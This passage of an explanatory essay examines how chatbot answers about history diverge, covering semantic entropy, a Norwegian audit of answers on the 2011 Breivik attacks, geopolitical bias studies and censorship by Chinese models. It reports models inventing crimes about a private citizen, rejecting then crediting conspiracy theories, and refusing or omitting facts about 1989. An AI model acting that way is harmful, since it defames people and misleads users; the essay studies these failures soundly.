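where *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, *H* is about 1.85 bits. If all ten answers meant the same, it would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be 3.32. A value near the top of that range is a warning that the model is probably guessing.

An account of a whole event contains so many claims that two accounts almost never have exactly the same meaning. For long answers, the method breaks the text into separate claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The method puts those questions to the original model several times and calculates the entropy for the claim. In a paragraph about the strike, the number of strikers might stay the same from run to run while the name of a union leader changes.

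High entropy suggests that a model may be inventing its answers, but does not prove it. A model can give different causes of the strike from one run to the next without having invented any of them, so the method works best on questions about numbers and dates.

A model's stated confidence is not very informative on its own. In the August test by Jordanov and colleagues, the five systems rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 85% of their answers about history, the highest share for any subject, but they split on more than half of those claims. The scores were more useful in combination. Across the whole collection, verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the claims where all five systems gave at least a 9, and on 54% of those where at least one gave a 6 or less.

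### Errors that come back every time

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every run, such as one it learned from its training text, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run.

The study of atrocities shows how common such errors can be. When Ulloa and colleagues repeated their questions four months later, 29 of the 37 wrong answers were wrong again. Of the eight that became right, six were Mixtral's answers in Khmer. Two runs are a small sample, but they suggest that anyone who relied on repetition alone would have mistaken most of the errors for knowledge.

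Many of them came from one question about Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan colonel whom many consider the mastermind of the 1994 genocide. The question was whether the international tribunal for Rwanda had convicted him of conspiracy to commit genocide. It convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity, but not of conspiracy. Only two of the ten answers were right, ChatGPT's in English and Claude's in French. At least six of the eight wrong answers recurred in the second round.

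The mistake is easy to understand, because when a text calls a man the mastermind of a genocide and mentions his conviction, a conspiracy conviction sounds likely. The error makes the tribunal's finding seem harsher than it was, so it hardly suggests sympathy with deniers. Deniers could still exploit it, since some critics cite the lack of a conspiracy conviction as evidence that nobody planned the genocide. Someone has to look up the judgment to find the error, because neither repeated runs nor a comparison of models would have exposed it.

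Repeated runs can also mislead if they are days apart. In the first five months of a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, chatbots made 39 major errors about false claims circulating online. Some gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept making the same mistake. The web had changed in the meantime, so a new answer was not necessarily due to chance. A researcher who wants to measure chance variation should make the runs close together.

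### Three patterns

Ten hypothetical runs on the Seattle strike show how to tell a guess from a learned error, and both of them from slanted framing.

| Ten answers to "How long did it last?" | Entropy | Result of a fact check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six days" four times, and three other lengths | 1.85 bits | Six wrong, in different ways | The model has not learned the fact and guesses |
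| "Three weeks" ten times | 0 bits | All wrong, in the same way | The model learned a mistake, or inferred one from a familiar pattern |
| "Six days" ten times, nine of them with "union bosses" | 0 bits | Nothing wrong | Framing, which may be part of a lean |

A program that groups answers by meaning can treat "union leaders" and "union bosses" as the same, so, like a fact check, it may miss the framing in the last row. Someone has to count the loaded words separately. A stable error can also be part of a lean. One wrong date doesn't indicate a lean, but a model that repeatedly understates the death tolls of one army's massacres probably has a lean as well as a problem with facts.

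ChatGPT's false answer about a Norwegian man was probably a guess. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had committed no such crimes, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

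The likely cause is that the model had very little text about him and filled in a life story from familiar elements of crime reporting. If so, repeated runs should have produced different stories, while the same accusation every time would suggest a source, such as an article about someone else. A single answer isn't enough to tell which happened, but a political lean can't explain the story, because no government or party has an interest in it. noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped giving the false story once it searched the web for information about people.

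The next example is harder to classify. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet nuclear site near Kyshtym in the Urals. Radiation spread over the surrounding villages, and the authorities hid the disaster. Ortu and colleagues use it in the opening illustration of their paper on historical revisionism. The prompt asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The model's label described a dam breach on a "Nyadverka River" on 24 August 1957 that swept away villages and killed hundreds. According to the caption, the model replaced the real disaster with a fictional narrative.

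The label leaves out the radiation, but that doesn't make it the Soviet version. Soviet officials said nothing or spoke of a small accident, whereas the label describes a catastrophe and mentions the human cost of rapid industrialisation, which Soviet censors would not have welcomed. The prompt never named Kyshtym, so the label may not be about that event at all. A label about a non-nuclear accident would also leave out radiation.

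The paper's scoring system cannot record this difference. Its four grades for answers that fail the first check are endorsement of the revisionist account, omission, false balance and mostly factual, and none fits an invented dam. The researchers also collected only one answer per model for each prompt, so they could not tell whether the model would invent the dam again.

Two further tests would help classify the answer. The simpler one is to repeat the prompt. If the next runs produce a mine collapse, a train crash and a factory fire, the first answer was a matter of chance. The other test is to ask about the Kyshtym accident by name. If the model then describes the explosion and the radiation correctly, it had the information and the first prompt was just too vague. If it still calls the accident minor, or repeatedly leaves out the contamination, its account is much closer to the one Soviet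 officials gave.

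## A closed criminal case: the attacks in Norway on 22 July 2011

Soviet secrecy and a vague prompt made the Kyshtym answer hard to classify. Answers about a closed criminal case should be easier to classify, because judges have tested the facts and anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with the judgment. If chatbots still give different accounts of such a case, missing evidence is probably not the main reason.

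### What the court and the inquiry established

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, set off a car bomb in Oslo's government district. He then went to the island of Utøya and shot people at the summer camp of the AUF, the Labour Party's youth organisation. *The 22 July case*, Oslo District Court's judgment of 24 August 2012, gives the details. The bomb went off at 15:25 and killed eight people. The attack on Utøya, where there were 564 people, began at about 17:21 and killed 69. The police arrested Breivik there at about 18:34. He admitted the acts, and the judgment is final.

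The main dispute at the trial was over Breivik's sanity. Two pairs of court-appointed psychiatrists had reached opposite conclusions, and the prosecutors had mainly asked for compulsory psychiatric care. According to the excerpts in Famous Trials' *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial*, the judges unanimously found that he had not been psychotic. They sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, with a minimum of ten. Unlike an ordinary prison sentence, preventive detention has no fixed end, because a court can extend it by five years at a time. A chatbot answer of "21 years in prison" has the right number but wrongly implies that he must be released after 21 years.

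The judgment can mislead as a reference account because it reprints the indictment, which describes Breivik as acting in a psychotic state. The judges rejected that description, so anyone who mistakes the indictment's text for the court's conclusion will get the sanity finding backwards. Small details also differ. The arrest time is about 18:35 in the indictment, a minute later than in the judges' own account, so a grader should accept either time.

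A court also leaves some questions open. The judges declined to look for a deeper psychological cause of the attacks, which they thought would be speculation, although they assumed that extremist ideology was part of the explanation. Kinander (2012), in *Etter applausen*, criticised the sanity finding, arguing that the court seemed to have dismissed all doubt. A chatbot that mentions such criticism is not denying the verdict. In *Punishment and the rule of law*, from 22. juli-senteret, the Norwegian centre for education about the attacks, a speaker regrets that people ended up ignoring the politics of an attack on the Labour Party and its youth. A reference account that followed the trial's main dispute might repeat this imbalance, and an answer that left the politics out might then get full marks.

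The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, also reported in August 2012. It concluded that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, and that the police could have stopped the shooting sooner. The commission opens its report by asking how Norwegian society could let this happen. In the University of Oslo's *Hvorfor virker terrorangrep så forutsigbare i ettertid?* (2026), the criminologist Heidi Mork Lomell objects that this wording implies that somebody *let* it happen. She also warns against hindsight. Investigators who know the attacker's name can search old registers for it, but the police had no name to look for beforehand.

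Some people believe that somebody let the attacks happen, or worse. Gram (2026), in *Demokratiet utfordres av algoritmestyrte konspirasjoner*, writes that conspiracy theories about the attacks still circulate after 15 years, and quotes a Facebook comment that calls Utøya "a planned affair". The attacks are therefore still contested, although the record is settled. A good answer has to say that the authorities failed to prevent the attacks without suggesting that they allowed them, and a careless choice of verb can blur the difference.

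### Nine models and 208 prompts

In July 2026 two Norwegian companies, Factiverse and Revontulet, published *Right facts, wrong framing*, a study of how chatbots handle these theories. Factiverse makes software that picks out checkable claims. Revontulet tracks extremism and terrorism, and its founder, Bjørn Ihler, survived the attacks. *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) explains how the study worked.

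Revontulet's analysts wrote 104 prompts in Norwegian and 104 in English. Some were neutral factual questions, while others used role-play, slanted wording or a false premise. Factiverse put the prompts to nine models. Each prompt had its own criterion, and two AI graders, xAI's Grok and an OpenAI model called GPT-sol, independently marked each answer as a pass, a fail or an error. An error meant the answer could not be graded, for instance because it was empty, the chatbot refused to engage or the grader censored itself.

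The companies give a total of 5,616, which is 208 prompts times nine models times three. The three could be three runs of each prompt, or one answer and two gradings, each of which uses a model once. Both readings are possible because Vatndal and colleagues call the 5,616 items "responses" in one place and "model interferences", presumably a slip for "inferences", in another. Three runs would have let the companies measure chance variation, but their article gives no figure for it.

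The models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 did worst. Some of the gap may reflect the models' age. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.2 with newer models such as the GPT-5.4 that Jordanov tested in May. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how the companies compare.

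Chance alone can't explain a gap of 32 points. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent prompts, the standard error of its score, which measures how far the score typically strays by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The Norwegian and English prompts probably cover the same questions, so it is safer to count 104 prompts than 208. The standard error is then about 4.7 points for the worst model and 1.9 for the best. The standard error of the difference between them is about 5 points, and the observed difference is more than six times that. Models close together in the ranking could easily have changed places, but the best model would have given users noticeably more answers that met the criteria than the worst.

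### Graders who disagree

A grader has to judge whether an answer meets the criteria, so meeting them is not quite the same as being accurate. The two graders' results differed by as much as 17 points, with Grok the more lenient. Vatndal and colleagues count this disagreement among their findings. They argue that a failure is more credible when both graders report it, since the graders come from different companies. Their agreement adds only some credibility, because models from different companies also share many errors.

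Two graders whose pass rates differ by 17 points can disagree on more than 17% of the answers, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. For example, Grok might pass 80% of a model's answers and GPT-sol 63%. If GPT-sol passes nothing that Grok fails, they disagree on 17% of the answers. But GPT-sol could also pass all of the 20% that Grok fails. Then only 43% of the answers would pass with both graders, 37% with Grok alone and 20% with GPT-sol alone, so the two would disagree on 57%.

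The best model would still be ahead of the worst even if its 96% came from Grok and the worst model's 64% came from the stricter GPT-sol. If 17 points is the largest gap between the two graders for any model, Grok would have given the worst model at most 81%, 15 points below the best. But in that case the choice of grader would account for about half of the published range, and the order of the models in the middle would mean very little.

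Both graders also come from companies whose models were in the test. The graders did not obviously favor those models, since GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 were among the worst, but an outside grader might still have been harsher. One check would be whether Grok was more lenient than GPT-sol by a larger margin on xAI's model than on the other models.

People checked some of the grading, but they concentrated on the failures. Revontulet's team reviewed the prompts with the highest failure rates, and Factiverse's software selected 989 claims for human review from answers that had failed or been flagged. This kind of review can correct the grade of a good answer that was wrongly failed, but it is much less likely to find a bad answer that both graders passed, and subtly slanted answers are the most likely to be missed.

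How errors are counted may also affect the scores. Some prompts asked for things that a chatbot should refuse, such as a tribute to the attacker. A grader could count a refusal as a pass, because it meets the criterion, or as an error, because the chatbot did not engage. If a model had 150 passes, 30 fails and 28 errors on the 208 prompts, its accuracy would be 72% with the errors included and 83% without them.

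### Rejecting a theory and then crediting it

Most of the models got the basic facts right and rejected the conspiracy theories, but some weakened the rejection later in the same answer by mentioning the "legitimate concerns" or "valid grievances" behind the theory. The companies call this pattern "reject, then launder". In their report, they describe it as the hardest failure to catch, because the model seems to have done the right thing (quoted in Jordaan, 2026, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*).

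The same thing could happen in an answer about the Seattle strike: "There was no plan for a revolution in Seattle. Still, the mayor's supporters correctly saw that the unions served foreign interests." The first sentence rejects the theory, but the second brings back the belief that made it attractive. A grader who checks only whether the answer denies a revolutionary plot will pass it.

Vatndal and colleagues give three replies to one leading question about the attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the premise outright. Llama called it "essential to consider the context and implications of such a claim", and Grok wrote that "nationalist perspectives correctly identify selective application of collective blame". Grok's reply is more serious because it endorses an argument, while Llama's is evasive and has almost no content. The endorsement comes mainly from the word "correctly". Without it, and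 with a phrase such as "nationalists claim", the sentence would report what some people believe.

A history of the attacks has to include that kind of reporting, since it can't explain Breivik's choice of targets without describing his ideology. One can also discuss immigration policy, or any other subject he wrote about, without helping his cause. An answer about the murders becomes a problem when it treats his picture of the enemy as a reasonable starting point. Hole (2026), in *Konspirasjonsteorier har aldri hatt bedre grobunn*, argues that conspiracy theories gave Breivik enemies and a language in which to defend violence. On that view, a chatbot that rejects the violence but presents the theory as credible leaves part of his justification unchallenged.

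Graders can check a death toll against the court's judgment, but the judges did not rule on whether any particular grievance was valid. A criterion that fails an answer for crediting "legitimate concerns" therefore requires graders to interpret the answer's framing, and reasonable graders may disagree. Some of the 17-point gap could come from such answers, but confirming this would require the individual marks.

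### The attacker's party

One false claim the study put to the models was that Breivik had no ties to a political party. He had been a member of the right-wing Progress Party. Several models agreed with the claim or did not challenge it, and only Claude Fable 5 corrected it without errors. OpenAI's model tried to correct it but gave the wrong years.

Even an apparently simple factual error like this one needs careful marking. The socialist news site WSWS (2012) dates his membership from 1997 to 2007. Other careful sources could give different years, because a party and its youth wing may keep separate lists, and a member may stop paying dues long before anyone removes his name. Vatndal and colleagues do not say which years they accepted. A fair criterion would accept any dates that a good source supports, or require only that the answer identify him as a former member.

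Agreeing with the false claim and failing to correct it are also different faults. A model that writes "he belonged to no party" has made a false statement, while one that answers the rest of the question without addressing the premise has omitted a correction, perhaps because it didn't detect the claim. A safety test can reasonably score both as failures, since either may leave the user with the same false belief. Counting them separately is better for working out the cause.

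As with Kyshtym, asking the question directly in a new conversation would also help. If the model's answer names the Progress Party, the model had accepted the user's premise in the earlier conversation. If the answer is that Breivik had no party, the model probably never learned the fact.

That result would also test a stronger claim about the study. EU DisinfoLab, a disinformation research group, hosted a webinar sponsored by Factiverse, and the announcement presents the audit as proof that the core problem is a flaw in how models reason about ideology, not a shortage of information. That explanation is plausible for an answer that states the facts correctly and then praises the attacker's cause, but it is only a guess for the party membership, where the cause could also be a data void, as in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

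### Why a low score is not a lean

The overall scores cannot show that any of the models leans toward the far right. The companies were testing whether models resist conspiracy theories, so the adversarial prompts they describe push the models toward the attacker's side. A model with far-right leanings would fail these prompts, but so would one that accepts whatever the user assumes.

To distinguish a political lean from agreeableness or poor information, researchers could test chatbots on pairs of false claims that err in opposite directions. For example, they could pair the claim that Breivik had no party ties with the claim that he was still an active party member in 2011. A model that accepts both is probably just agreeable or badly informed. A model that accepts only the claim that favours the party, over many such pairs and repeated runs, is more likely to have a lean. The pairs would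 also need to cover other events. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older chatbots on nine conspiracy theories, including theories about the murder of John F. Kennedy, a range wide enough to show whether a chatbot has a general weakness or trouble with one subject.

The published scores also combine neutral and adversarial prompts, which can make very different models look alike. If half the prompts are neutral and half adversarial, a model that passes all the neutral ones and 28% of the adversarial ones scores 64%, and so does a model that passes 64% of each. A pupil who asks plain questions for a school essay would be much better off with the first model. The scores also depend on what share of the prompts the analysts chose to make adversarial. If 80% were neutral, the first model would score about 86% and the second would still score 64%.

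Keeping the types apart is not difficult. The company NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes prompts written for three kinds of user, including people who ask leading questions and people who want to produce propaganda. Labelling prompts this way lets researchers report results separately for each kind of user. Factiverse and Revontulet could probably do the same with the answers they already have.

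GPT-5.2's results show how much the type of request can matter. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. Several leading models could move people's beliefs substantially in either direction, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, even though it was among the worst models in the Norwegian study.

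These results are compatible because a conspiratorial assumption inside an ordinary question is harder to recognise than an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. Vatndal and colleagues found that models were far better at refusing blunt requests than at noticing such assumptions, although some of the refusals were inconsistent. A poor score in this study therefore does not mean that a model readily spreads conspiracy theories, and a good score in the American experiments does not mean that it will correct a user's false premise.

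Outsiders can't settle these questions because the companies have not released the full data. The companies cite the sensitivity of the material and say they will consider individual requests for more detail. Their caution is understandable, since many of the answers contain extremist content. But they could release scores for each type of prompt, or the neutral questions with their criteria, with little risk of harm, and doing so would address several of the objections.

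Independent checks would be especially useful here because both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Factiverse sells claim detection, and Revontulet sells threat intelligence and advice on complying with regulation. Their article recommends that governments commission regular independent audits of chatbots, which either company could sell. These interests do not make their results wrong, and few others would have had the expertise to write the prompts.

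### When the record changes

A court record is a good standard only if it is up to date. On 28 February 1986 a gunman killed Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, on a street in Stockholm. Reuters' *Who killed Swedish Prime Minister Olof Palme?* (2026) recounts that a court convicted one man, who later went free. In 2020 prosecutors closed the case and named another man as their main suspect. He had died years earlier, so he never stood trial. A review in 2025 absolved him but kept the case closed.

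Norway's courts closed the 22 July case by establishing who had committed the crime, whereas Swedish prosecutors closed the investigation into Olof Palme's murder without a conviction. The correct answer to "Who killed Olof Palme?" is that nobody has established it, but a chatbot that has learned to guess when it doesn't know may name a killer anyway.

The best answer to this question has also changed. A model whose training text ends in 2024 may reply that the prosecutors' main suspect was a man who has since died. That was their position in 2024, and the model did not invent it or favour anyone. An *outdated answer* matches an earlier version of the record but not the current one. It is a cause of divergence distinct from chance, hallucination and lean.

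Researchers can detect it by comparing each answer with two dated reference accounts. The following answers are invented.

| Answer to "Who killed Olof Palme?" | Record in 2021 | Record in 2026 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows, and the case is closed." | Acceptable, though it omits the main suspect | Correct | The answer is up to date, or general enough to have stayed true |
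| "Prosecutors have a main suspect, who is dead." | Correct | Wrong | Outdated information |
| "A court convicted a man of the murder." | Misleading, because he later went free | Misleading for the same reason | Omission |
| "South African agents did it." | An unproven theory stated as fact | The same | A guess if other runs name other culprits; possibly a lean if this one keeps returning |

National versions could appear in the last row. Over the years people have blamed South Africa's apartheid-era security services, right-wing extremists within the Swedish state, various lone gunmen and what Reuters calls "Kurdish freedom fighters", a phrase that many Turkish readers would dispute. If chatbots from different countries consistently preferred different culprits, that would be worth investigating. If they differed over the 2020 suspect, the more likely cause would be the dates of their training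 text.

An outdated answer should persist across repeated runs and neutral rewordings, much as a lean would. But it should depend on the age of the training text, so that two models of the same age from rival companies give the old version while a newer model from either company gives the new one. Turning on web search should usually correct it, though Full Fact's trial suggests that it won't always.

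Training on newer text may not be enough either. For five years, articles about the murder could describe the dead man as the main suspect, and only those written since the 2025 review can mention that he was absolved. A model trained on both may still repeat the more common version. If it does, but gives the review's decision when asked directly, the case resembles Sand's example of a popular story crowding out a rarer one.

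Breivik's guilt and the number of people he killed are settled, but his legal position can still change. His ten-year minimum term has passed, a court heard his parole application in 2022, and other courts may have to decide whether to extend his detention. Questions about his present legal position therefore need a recent reference account, but the 2012 judgment can still be used for questions about what happened on Utøya.

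## Do models favour particular countries or political sides?

The Norwegian study could not reveal a political lean, because its adversarial prompts all pushed toward the same side. A better test shows a model both sides of many disputes and counts how often the model takes each side. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, by Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), does this with real historical events.

### Two viewpoints and four answers

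Salnikov and colleagues collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, such as the First Opium War, the Suez Crisis and the recent trade war between the United States and China. In each event, two countries out of the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union were opponents or had different views. The researchers prepared a neutral description of the event and a statement of each country's view. A model then had to decide whether the first view was correct, the second was correct, both were equally correct, or both were incorrect or misleading.

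The American statement on the Greek Civil War of 1946–49 is that the United States gave "crucial support" to the Greek government and helped it resist communism through the Truman Doctrine. The Soviet statement describes a popular movement for self-determination and objects to interference by "certain Western powers".

When the two countries were the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 81% of its answers and the Chinese view in 19%. GigaChat-Max, from the Russian company Sber, chose the American view in 71% and the Chinese in 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose the American view only slightly more often than the Chinese, and their most common answer was that both views were equally correct.

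These percentages come from 14 events. Each model judged every event three times, at slightly different temperatures, so 81% means 34 of 42 answers. But the three answers about an event are not independent. A model that chooses the American text about an event once will probably choose it all three times, so the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 42.

In results that count each event once, GPT-4o-mini chose the American side in 11 of the 14 events and the Chinese side in 3. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The other comparisons make chance a much less likely explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also chose the American view over the British one in 9 of 11 events and over the Soviet one in 19 of 25. Altogether, it chose the American side 39 times and the opposing side 9 times.

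### The home side and the American side

If models favoured their makers' countries, Qwen should prefer the Chinese view and GigaChat the Soviet view, which is the closest to a Russian view in the data. Each pair of numbers in the following table gives the percentage of events in which a model chose its home side, then the percentage in which it chose the opponent. In the remaining events, the model judged the two views equally correct or equally wrong.

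| Model | Home side | Against the US | Against the UK | Against China | Against the USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | – | 82 to 18 | 79 to 21 | 76 to 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | – | 27 to 9 | 29 to 21 | 24 to 16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 21 to 29 | 37 to 42 | – | 28 to 28 |
| GigaChat-Max | USSR | 28 to 64 | 27 to 55 | 21 to 45 | – |

The Russian model chose the Soviet view less often than the opposing one in all three comparisons, and the Chinese model never preferred the Chinese view. This is evidence against models simply favouring their home country, although the Soviet Union is an imperfect stand-in for Russia. The results fit better with a shared lean toward the American side.

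The models' choices could also reflect the quality of the texts. Other chatbots (Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini) drafted some of the statements, which the researchers then revised. In the Greek example, the American statement names a specific policy, while the Soviet one is vague about who did what. A model that favours specific writing would choose the American statement regardless of country. In some disputes, one government's version may also be closer to the evidence, and in that case choosing it would not be a bias. The study had no reference account to check this against.

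The order of the options is another possible cause, since models sometimes choose an option because of its place in a list. The prompt template always puts the view of "Country A" first, and Salnikov and colleagues don't report a test with the order reversed. The United States came first in the comparison with China, so a tendency to choose the first option would have looked like a preference for America. But it came second in the comparisons with Britain and the Soviet Union, and both GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat still chose it more often. So the order can't explain the whole pattern, but it may have distorted individual figures.

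Bladon and Bent avoided both problems by swapping the order of the countries and using the same invented incidents for every pair. Qwen 2.5 favoured China by about 18 to 1 in their test, but slightly preferred the American view in the historical test. The historical test used a version of Qwen 2.5 about ten times as large and also allowed the answer "both equally correct", which Qwen gave 38% of the time.

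Qwen's lean also depended on how it answered. The odds of 18 to 1 come from the probabilities it assigned to the two countries before writing anything. When Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two first, the odds fell to about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly. Someone who asks about history usually gets a written account, so a strong lean in one-letter answers may overstate the lean that person would see.

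Still, the one-letter answers show that a country's name can be enough to create a preference. Bladon and Bent also tried invented countries, and Qwen ranked the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" first and the English-sounding "Bretherland" last. Because Zhaodong doesn't exist, Qwen cannot have been repeating what people say about it. The French model Mistral ranked Bretherland first. But the other three Chinese models in the study were near neutral or slightly against China, and Mistral disfavoured France when the questions were in English. Where a company is based therefore doesn't tell us much about which side its model will take.

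Models' ratings of living politicians are similarly mixed. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed audit, had DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and an OpenAI model rate six leaders on a five-point scale. Mistral rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, no higher than the other models did, and Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, highly despite the views of its owner, Elon Musk. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, which the audit calls *relative bias*, but it rated Macron higher than Xi. The audit calls a difference among one model's own ratings *absolute bias*. A news story could accurately report either of DeepSeek's biases and give readers opposite impressions.

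### An American model made from a Chinese one

Celli and Samal (2025), in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for national differences without asking models to take sides. They had three American and three Chinese models each produce a table about Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. The models estimated population and territory, and coded how equal each society was and whether its elite ruled mainly through force, wealth, information or infrastructure. If national culture shapes a model's account of history, tables by models from the same country should resemble each other more than tables by models from different countries.

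The researchers found this pattern for only two of the four measures, elite power and territory. On average, the Chinese models attributed power more to force and the American models more to wealth. Such a difference could affect how a chatbot explains a revolution, for example, even if all its dates are correct.

One weakness of the comparison is that its large "American" model, Perplexity's R1 1776, is a version of its large Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. The two models' tables had a correlation of only 0.34 for elite power and 0.27 for territory, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The retraining may have changed the model's answers about elite power, but it is hard to see why it would have changed its answers about territory, such as the size of France.

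Chance and error are more likely explanations for the territory results, since DeepSeek's figures matched the real ones poorly and each model produced its table only once. The Chinese models also made more mistakes about which states existed at a given time, such as placing the Qing dynasty in 1600, but 21 of their 24 errors came from the small model Yi 1.5. Celli and Samal call their study preliminary.

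### Swapped labels and a patriotic instruction

Salnikov and colleagues also tested whether models were responding to a country's name or to the content of its view. Their basic prompt did not name the country behind each view, though the texts often made it obvious. When they added correct country labels, GigaChat's choice of the American view over the Chinese one fell from 71% to 14%, and its most common answer became that both were equally correct. GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American view fell only from 81% to 71%. If GigaChat had favoured the name "USA", the labels should have made it choose the American view more often. Perhaps the labels made it more obvious that the question was political, and GigaChat answered more cautiously as a result.

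Next the researchers swapped the labels, so that each country's view carried the other's name. Llama's share of "both incorrect or misleading" answers rose from 5% to 76%, Qwen's from 10% to 67% and GPT-4o-mini's from zero to 43%. The researchers suggest confusion as a possible reason, but "both incorrect or misleading" may well be the right answer. In the Greek example, swapping the labels would have the Soviet Union praising the Truman Doctrine and the United States condemning Western interference. A careful historian would reject both attributions as false. If so, the test mostly measures whether a model detects the mismatch, and GigaChat, which called both views incorrect only 14% of the time, detected it least often.

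A fair swap of names has to leave the story coherent. This is easy with an invented incident but usually impossible with real history. For example, an account that calls the Truman Doctrine a Soviet policy makes no sense. Researchers could instead have the model rate each statement separately, with and without its correct label. The difference between the ratings would measure the label's effect.

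Asking the models for an unbiased answer, free from stereotypes, had little effect. It moved GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American view over the Chinese from 81% to 83%. The instruction "You are a Chinese patriot" made all four models choose the Chinese view in at least 93% of their answers. It also affected disputes that did not involve China. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the Soviet view over the American one rose from 16% of events to 48%, although China and the Soviet Union were rivals for much of the Cold War. The models could evidently produce answers favouring either side, so their choices under the plain prompt do not reflect a lack of information about the other side.

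### Refusal, omission and falsehood about 1989

A model that must choose one of four options cannot refuse to answer, and Chinese models differ most clearly from others in their refusals. The best-known example is the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in Beijing in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters and bystanders. China's government censors discussion of it. A chatbot can decline to discuss the event, describe the protests but leave out the killings, or deny that the killings happened. A refusal makes it obvious that something is missing, but a reader who knows little about 1989 may not notice an omission or a falsehood.

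In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics and history. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations per model, so a few chance answers could not distort the results. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for any non-Chinese model was 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals, which could mean that they left information out.

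The difference in accuracy was smaller. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, had a rate of about 8%, within the range of the non-Chinese models. Refusal and inaccuracy therefore don't always occur together.

"Completely inaccurate" still combines omission with falsehood, and Pan and Xu do not report how common each was. In their examples of such answers, one model described internet censorship in China as lawful management and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another replied that there was no official information identifying Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, as a democracy activist. A third called Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, a Japanese scientist known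 for his work on nuclear weapons.

The answer about Liu looks like an ordinary hallucination. The Chinese authorities treated him as a criminal, so repeating their version would not explain why a model called him a physicist. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some inaccurate answers may come from a lack of training text. Censorship could still be an indirect cause, since removing mentions of Liu leaves little text about him to train on.

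How often the Chinese models refused to answer depended on the historical topic. According to the supplement to Pan and Xu, BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the 1989 protests. It rarely refused questions in a group on history that included the Great Famine and the Cultural Revolution, and the other Chinese models followed much the same pattern. A study that tested only one of these topics could therefore misjudge how willing the models are to discuss Chinese history.

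Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to keep generative AI from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't explain it. The language of the question also mattered less than where the model came from. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the rules, refused least, but its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove what caused the refusals.

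Some more recent models still refuse. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), a Qwen model refused in 23 of its 27 answers about 1989, including all nine in English, but in only three answers on everything else. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about the critical ones. The drop was less than ten percentage points for ten of the nineteen models tested.

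As in the Norwegian study, the way researchers score a refusal can change the result. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) grades answers from 0 for false to 100 for accurate, and gives a refusal 50. A model that refuses every question therefore gets the same average as one that answers half the questions accurately and the rest falsely, though only the second misleads users. Reporting the share of refusals separately would let readers tell the two apart.

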